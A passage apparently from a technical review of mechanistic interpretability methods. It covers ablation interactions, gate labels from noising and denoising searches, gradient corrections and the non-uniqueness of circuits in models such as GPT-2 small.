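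There are few direct comparisons of interactions. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of early MLPs with averages over year-01 prompts gave similar interactions to replacing them with outputs from single year-01 prompts. The interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 changed most, from +0.134 to +0.087. Both replacements keep what all year-01 prompts have in common, so this is a milder test than a comparison with zeros.

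The size of the replacement can also change a component's role. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of two core neurons in Gemma-2-9B with their activations on the partner statement, then pushed them up to four times as far. Of four later neurons, two switched to supporting the verdict at the ordinary replacement, a third at twice the distance, and the last by four times the distance.

An ablation also has to change the right activations. Huang found code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so the slice contained contributions from every head. The resulting damage correlated at only 0.057 with the damage from correctly ablating single heads, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

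### Disagreement without repair

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint by Khemais, shows that in a linear model, swapping in a component's output from another prompt can change the answer even when removing the component does not. This can happen without anything repairing the removal, so the pattern alone is not proof of repair.

Swapping in a component's value from another prompt changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while removing the component changes the score by its contribution on the current prompt. In one example, the model chooses answer 1 when its score is positive and answer 2 when it is negative. The score on the current prompt is −1, and each of three components contributes −0.5 on this prompt and +1 on the other.

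| Change to one component | Effect on the score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in its output from the other prompt | +1.5 | +0.5 | Changes |
| Remove it | +0.5 | −0.5 | Stays the same |

Removing all three raises the score to +0.5 and changes the answer. The components look redundant if we measure only the answer, but their effects on the score are exactly additive.

Khemais also reports results for a small trained transformer that looks up values by key. Swapping the output of its first-layer MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, and the median change in the score was 1.043 times the difference between the two prompts. Ablating the weights that feed the same MLP still left 57% of answers correct. The result fits the theory but doesn't rule out repair in that network, because Khemais didn't freeze the later components. The linear example is stronger evidence and is enough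 to show that the disagreement alone doesn't establish self-repair.

### Uncertainty and the cost of testing pairs

Each interaction combines four scores, so it needs its own confidence interval. The best procedure is to calculate the interaction for each prompt and then average the results, because this cancels differences between prompts that affect all four scores equally.

With 1,000 pairs of prompts, the interaction between backup head 10.1 and the name movers was +0.017, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.009. With 100 pairs, the interval would be about plus or minus 0.028, too wide to distinguish the result from zero. Even when the average is estimated precisely, the effect on a single prompt can be far from it. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its average.

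Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small requires 10,296 joint ablations, or about 10 million runs of the model with 1,000 prompts each. Even if no pair interacted, about 515 of the 95% intervals for the interaction would exclude zero by chance. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form only 325 pairs, but choosing heads by their single effects can leave out those that become important when others are ablated.

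Huang's design for testing single heads would also work for pairs. Huang selects candidate heads on one half of the prompts, measures their effect on the other half and compares it with that of 1,000 random sets. Ablating the five selected heads lowered log-probability on the copying task by 0.412 nats, against an average of 0.029 for random heads. Under the same checks, the evidence that the selected heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic was suggestive at first (p = 0.078) but weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

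A cut-off for negligible interactions that is chosen on some sets of ablations may not work on others. Khemais measured interactions in 14 sets and found an apparent gap between those that an additive model described well and those it described badly. A cut-off based on this gap misclassified nine of all 39 possible sets, including six of the 25 new ones. Larger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions (rank correlation −0.83), but no single cut-off separated the well-described sets from the badly described ones.

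## Inferring the wiring from the pattern of effects

Researchers usually know the effects of their ablations and want to infer the wiring that produced them. This inference is uncertain because an interaction of any given sign has more than one possible cause. Measuring the damage from ablating A, B and both together narrows the possible wirings, and a further test can often distinguish between those that remain.

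### What each sign can mean

In the table, B is in the same layer as A or a later one. Holding B means freezing its output at its clean value, and the last column shows how this changes the damage from ablating A.

| Interaction | Wiring that can produce it | Damage from A when B is held |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Chain: A's signal helps the answer and passes through B | Falls |
| Negative | Both required: a later step needs A and B, which work in parallel | Stays the same |
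| Zero | Separate paths: A and B add to the output independently | Stays the same |
| Zero | Cancellation: a negative and a positive interaction offset each other | Usually changes |
| Positive | Overdetermination: A and B together supply more than the output can use | Stays the same |
| Positive | Backup: B contributes more when A is missing | Rises |
| Positive | Counterweight: B opposes the answer in proportion to A's signal | Rises |

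These rows assume a score such as the logit difference, since a floor or threshold in the score can change the sign by itself.

The query and key of an attention head, for example, are parallel inputs that are both required. Cutting either one removes the whole match, so cutting the query, the key, or both does the same damage, as in a complete chain.

An average interaction of zero is also ambiguous, because an interaction of +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half averages to zero. Even when effects are reliably additive, we can infer little from this about what the components do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured the effect of zeroing each of the 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the sum of the single-neuron effects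 predicted the subset effects almost perfectly. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that it carried information about a particular city.

### Holding one component fixed

Suppose ablating A lowers the logit difference by 6 units, ablating B lowers it by 5, and ablating both lowers it by 7. The interaction is 7 − 6 − 5 = −4, which could come from a chain or from two parallel inputs that are both required. To find out which, the experimenter ablates A again while holding B at its clean value. If the logit difference now falls by only 2 units, 4 of the 6 units of A's effect pass through B. If it still falls by 6, none of A's effect passes through B.

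The table compares two networks, a chain and a parallel network. Each ablation (A alone, B alone, or A and B together) does the same damage in both networks. In the chain, A sends 2 units directly to the output and 4 through B, which also adds 1 unit of its own. In the parallel network, A adds 2 units, B adds 1, and a later component adds 4 only if it receives signals from both A and B.

| Test | Chain | Both required |
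|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 6 | 6 |
| Ablate B | 5 | 5 |
| Ablate both | 7 | 7 |
| Ablate A while holding B | 2 | 6 |
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | 6 | 2 |

The last row is a denoising test, which also distinguishes the two networks. In the chain, restoring A also restores B's response to it. In the parallel network, B is still corrupted after A is restored, so the 4 units stay missing.

The holding test also splits any interaction into two parts:

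part through B = D(A) − D(A while holding B)

part where A and B meet = D(A and B) − D(B) − D(A while holding B)

I(A,B) = part where A and B meet − part through B

In the chain, these parts are 4 and 0, so the interaction is 0 − 4 = −4. In the parallel network, they are 0 and −4, so the interaction is also −4 − 0 = −4. After the name movers were removed, the same split separated the backup heads' changed output from their ordinary output.

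The split can also reveal a cancellation. Suppose the joint damage were 11 instead of 7, so that A and B looked additive. If ablating A with B held fixed did only 2 units of damage, the other 4 would still run through B, offset by an interaction of +4 where the signals meet. Ablating MLP 1 while holding MLP 3 fixed could show whether this explains their near-zero interaction in GPT-2 small.

The test doesn't show that A feeds B directly, because holding B at its clean value blocks every route from A into B, including routes through other components. Components that the experimenter doesn't hold can still respond to the ablation. Combining an ablated A with a clean B may also create a state that no real prompt produces, and later components may react to it in unusual ways.

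Geneticists make the same inference when they compare organisms carrying two mutations with organisms carrying one. According to *A tale of two serines*, a yeast study, if a double mutant is no more sensitive to radiation than the more sensitive single mutant, that suggests both genes act in one pathway. Much greater sensitivity than in either single mutant suggests separate pathways that repair the same damage, and sensitivity equal to the sum of the two suggests that the genes act independently on different damage. *Microsporidia Intracellular Development Relies on Myc Interaction Network Transcription Factors* counted parasite spores in infected worms. Disabling the genes *mdl-1* and *mxl-1* together reduced spores no more than disabling either one, which suggests that they act together. Disabling *mdl-1* and *mxl-2* reduced spores further, which suggests that they act in parallel. Geneticists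 face the same ambiguities. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* treats independent effects as multiplying rather than adding, and notes that a worse-than-expected double mutant doesn't rule out a shared pathway.

### Separating gates by noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues introduced the AND, OR and ADDER gates. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, which avoids testing every pair of connections.

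One corrupted input stops an AND gate, one restored input switches on an OR gate, and an ADDER responds to either change. Comparing the two sets of connections therefore gives a label to each:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

These labels describe how signals combine at a receiver, so they don't identify serial chains. In a chain with no other inputs, corrupting any link stops the signal and restoring any link brings it back. Both searches therefore find every link and label it ADDER, although the effect of ablating two links together is strongly sub-additive.

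The gates also explain why a circuit can pass one standard test and fail another. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output by itself, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because cutting that connection stops the gate.

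Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections in GPT-2 small on three tasks. Circuits found by both searches were more complete than those found by noising alone, since removing them hurt the model more at the same size. They also varied less between random seeds. With 5,000 connections on the IOI task, combining the searches reduced the average difference between two circuits by about 510 connections when the search learned which ones to keep, by 127 when it tested connections one by one, and by 15 when it used gradients.

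The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and both were more faithful than the denoising circuits. This is expected from the gates, since a second connection into an OR gate does not increase faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison labels them AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the comparison labels some ADDER connections OR. Chen and colleagues call this "misalignment". They tested a 100-connection noising circuit against denoising circuits of 60 to 140 connections and found the misalignment acceptable when the sizes were about equal.

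They therefore give both circuits roughly the same number of connections. If the two sets were exactly equal in size, the number of connections found only in one would equal the number found only in the other, and the method would report as many AND connections as OR connections whatever the wiring. These counts are therefore poor evidence about how common each gate is.

The functions that the gates join are more informative. Chen and colleagues labelled the connections in the IOI circuit and compared these labels with the known roles of the heads.

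| Gate | What it usually joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Different functions | An induction head receives input from duplicate-token and previous-token heads |
| OR | Several components with the same function | An S-Inhibition head receives input from several induction heads |
| ADDER | Early and late functions, often with MLPs | A name mover receives input from every stage between the duplicate-token and S-Inhibition heads |

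OR gates usually connect nearby layers. This pattern makes sense because components with the same function are more likely to be interchangeable, and because the head roles came from earlier work rather than from the gate labels. However, the pattern comes from one search method on one task. Ablating two of the induction heads that feed the same S-Inhibition head would test an OR label directly, since their interaction should be positive if the label is correct.

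Such patterns are easier to interpret in the IOI circuit than they would be in most models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the circuit's heads fall into distinct functional groups, which researchers had established independently. When functions are spread across many components, an interaction may mix several relationships and have no clear interpretation.

### What automatic searches miss

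Most automatic searches use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. Suppose either A or B is enough to produce a behaviour.

A greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any that seem unimportant. When either of two connections, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour, the search can remove A without harm, but it then keeps B because removing B as well would destroy the behaviour. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

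A gradient estimate scores each connection with all the others intact, so neither A nor B seems to matter and the search misses both.

A search with learned masks adjusts all the connections together to preserve the output with as few connections as possible. It keeps either A or B, because keeping both makes the circuit larger without preserving the output any better. The starting values of the masks determine which one it keeps.

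Chen and colleagues confirmed these failures in a toy transformer with two heads. With denoising, the same failures affect AND gates instead. Conditional co-ablation can find a missing backup, but only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem inside individual attention heads. A head converts its attention scores into weights that sum to 1, then uses them to average the values at different positions. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the interaction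 is +1.

The gradient misses this redundancy. If s is the weight at each position and g is the effect of that weight on the output, the gradient for the score at position j is

sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, the first two positions have equal effects, so their difference is zero, and the third has no weight. The gradient is therefore zero even though the first two positions supply the whole output.

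Edin and colleagues spread the weights more evenly when calculating the gradient, but leave the model's ordinary run unchanged. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08 for the first position, so the score no longer seems irrelevant. They also hold the normalization scale constant, which stops the other components from appearing to compensate through it.

Their third correction applies when two inputs are both required. In their example, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the attention score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the whole product once through the query and again through the key. They therefore divide the gradient by two.

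With these corrections, their method averaged 2.13 on a public benchmark for finding circuits. The best earlier gradient method tested on every task averaged 1.56, and random choice averaged 0.27. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, their method scored 2.24, slightly below the 2.30 of the much slower method that tests each connection directly. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether a connection helps or hurts, it did about as well as the earlier gradient methods.

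The correction for redundant attention seems to matter least. Edin and colleagues removed each correction in turn on a related task, ranking the words that most influence an answer. For yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the division by two, to 0.37 without the fixed normalization and to 0.53 without the attention correction. Redundancy was common, averaging 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. In the instances they examined, removing the two largest scores together did more damage than the total from removing each separately. But they had selected these instances for having positions with similar effects, so the result doesn't show how attention scores interact in general.

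The corrections can also overshoot. Dividing by two suits a signal that feeds the query and key equally, but it also halves the estimate for a head that feeds only the query, where there was no double counting. The attention correction assumes that a change disturbs all the redundant scores together, which may not be true. Each connection still gets a single number, so the corrections may improve its rank without identifying the gate it belongs to.

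### Skill paths

Ablating an edge into an MLP can affect several paths at once, because the MLP's output doesn't split into a separate part for each input. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to avoid this by giving each input its own term:

MLP(A + B) = MLP(A) + MLP(B) + compensation

The compensation term is the part of the output that the separate responses don't account for. The AND-gate neuron described earlier outputs 1 when A and B each send 1 unit. Its separate responses to A and B are both zero, so the compensation term is 1.

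If the MLP outputs zero when it has no input, the compensation equals the interaction between A and B with the sign reversed. The decomposition reproduces the model's output exactly, but does so by moving the interaction into a separate component. The skill paths leave out that component, so in this example they would omit the whole effect.

To find the paths for a skill, *Skill Path* starts from circuits found by greedy search in GPT-2 small, each averaged over ten text samples. It compares each circuit with the circuits for two altered versions of the text, which are designed to remove the skill but keep other influences on the answer. A path counts as part of the skill if it often appears for the original text and not for the altered versions.

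The three skills are using the previous token, induction, and in-context learning (following a pattern set by examples in the prompt). On induction samples, removing 500 random paths reduced the circuit's agreement with its original output to 29%, while removing the 466 induction paths reduced it to zero, so the induction paths matter more than random ones. But on the same samples, removing the previous-token paths left only 8% agreement and removing the in-context learning paths left none, so the test doesn't show that a set of paths is specific to its skill.

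Chen, Yang and colleagues take this to mean that simpler skills form part of more complex ones. In support, they report that 74% of the connections in the induction paths also appear in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary circuits found by the same search. If the shared paths help both skills, ablating the two sets together should have a sub-additive effect. They removed only one set at a time, so they didn't test this prediction.

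### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Redundancy can also make several circuits do equally well on the usual tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple case in which A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest one doesn't decide between them.

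Testing single interventions distinguishes between circuits that otherwise reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. If the input is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when the experimenter sets B to 0, so only the circuit containing both behaves like the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) also found multiple circuits that reproduced the behaviour of small trained networks with no error.

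The same problem appears in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice the number expected from random sets of those sizes. Both circuits preferred the correct name on every prompt. The researchers then found 20 circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank as the number of circuits grew. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could still find others that worked after excluding any one of the three.

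Either circuit is enough by itself, but the two don't behave like a true OR gate, which would keep working after one circuit was removed. Removing one circuit from the full model left it correct only about 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names, even though most of the other circuit was still there. Either the few connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is gone.

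Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backups because each supports the task during normal operation. Their tests are weaker evidence for that claim, since setting about 96% of the connections to zero is far from normal operation. An optimizer choosing among about 32,000 connections may find combinations that work alone but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

Separate groups of neurons can also each break a behaviour even when there aren't several mechanisms behind it. Yavuz asked three models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the main character made "Simba" score higher than the correct answer, "Scar". The same procedure changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 tests across the three models. In 17 of those 28 tests, two subsets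 with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own.

Separate subsets of neurons can each reverse the answer even if their effects are additive, when the correct answer has only a small lead. If ablating each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 and the lead is 3.5, ablating any four reverses the answer, and the 12 neurons can be split into three such sets. In Yavuz's tests, separate subsets each reversed the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

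The effects were also close to additive, with only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacting beyond Yavuz's 5% threshold. Even so, subsets did roughly 20% less damage than the sum of their single effects. Many small interactions could explain this. A group of 12 has 66 pairs, so an average interaction of less than half a percent of the group's effect would be enough, far below the threshold.

Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare tokens from five Pythia models. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most frequency groups achieved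 at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained models to follow two different rules, and their method correctly found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits can overstate their accuracy. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

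But different circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that functioned differently. Researchers can check whether circuits are interchangeable by testing each one on the prompts used to find the others, as Makou and colleagues did, but not by comparing lists of connections.
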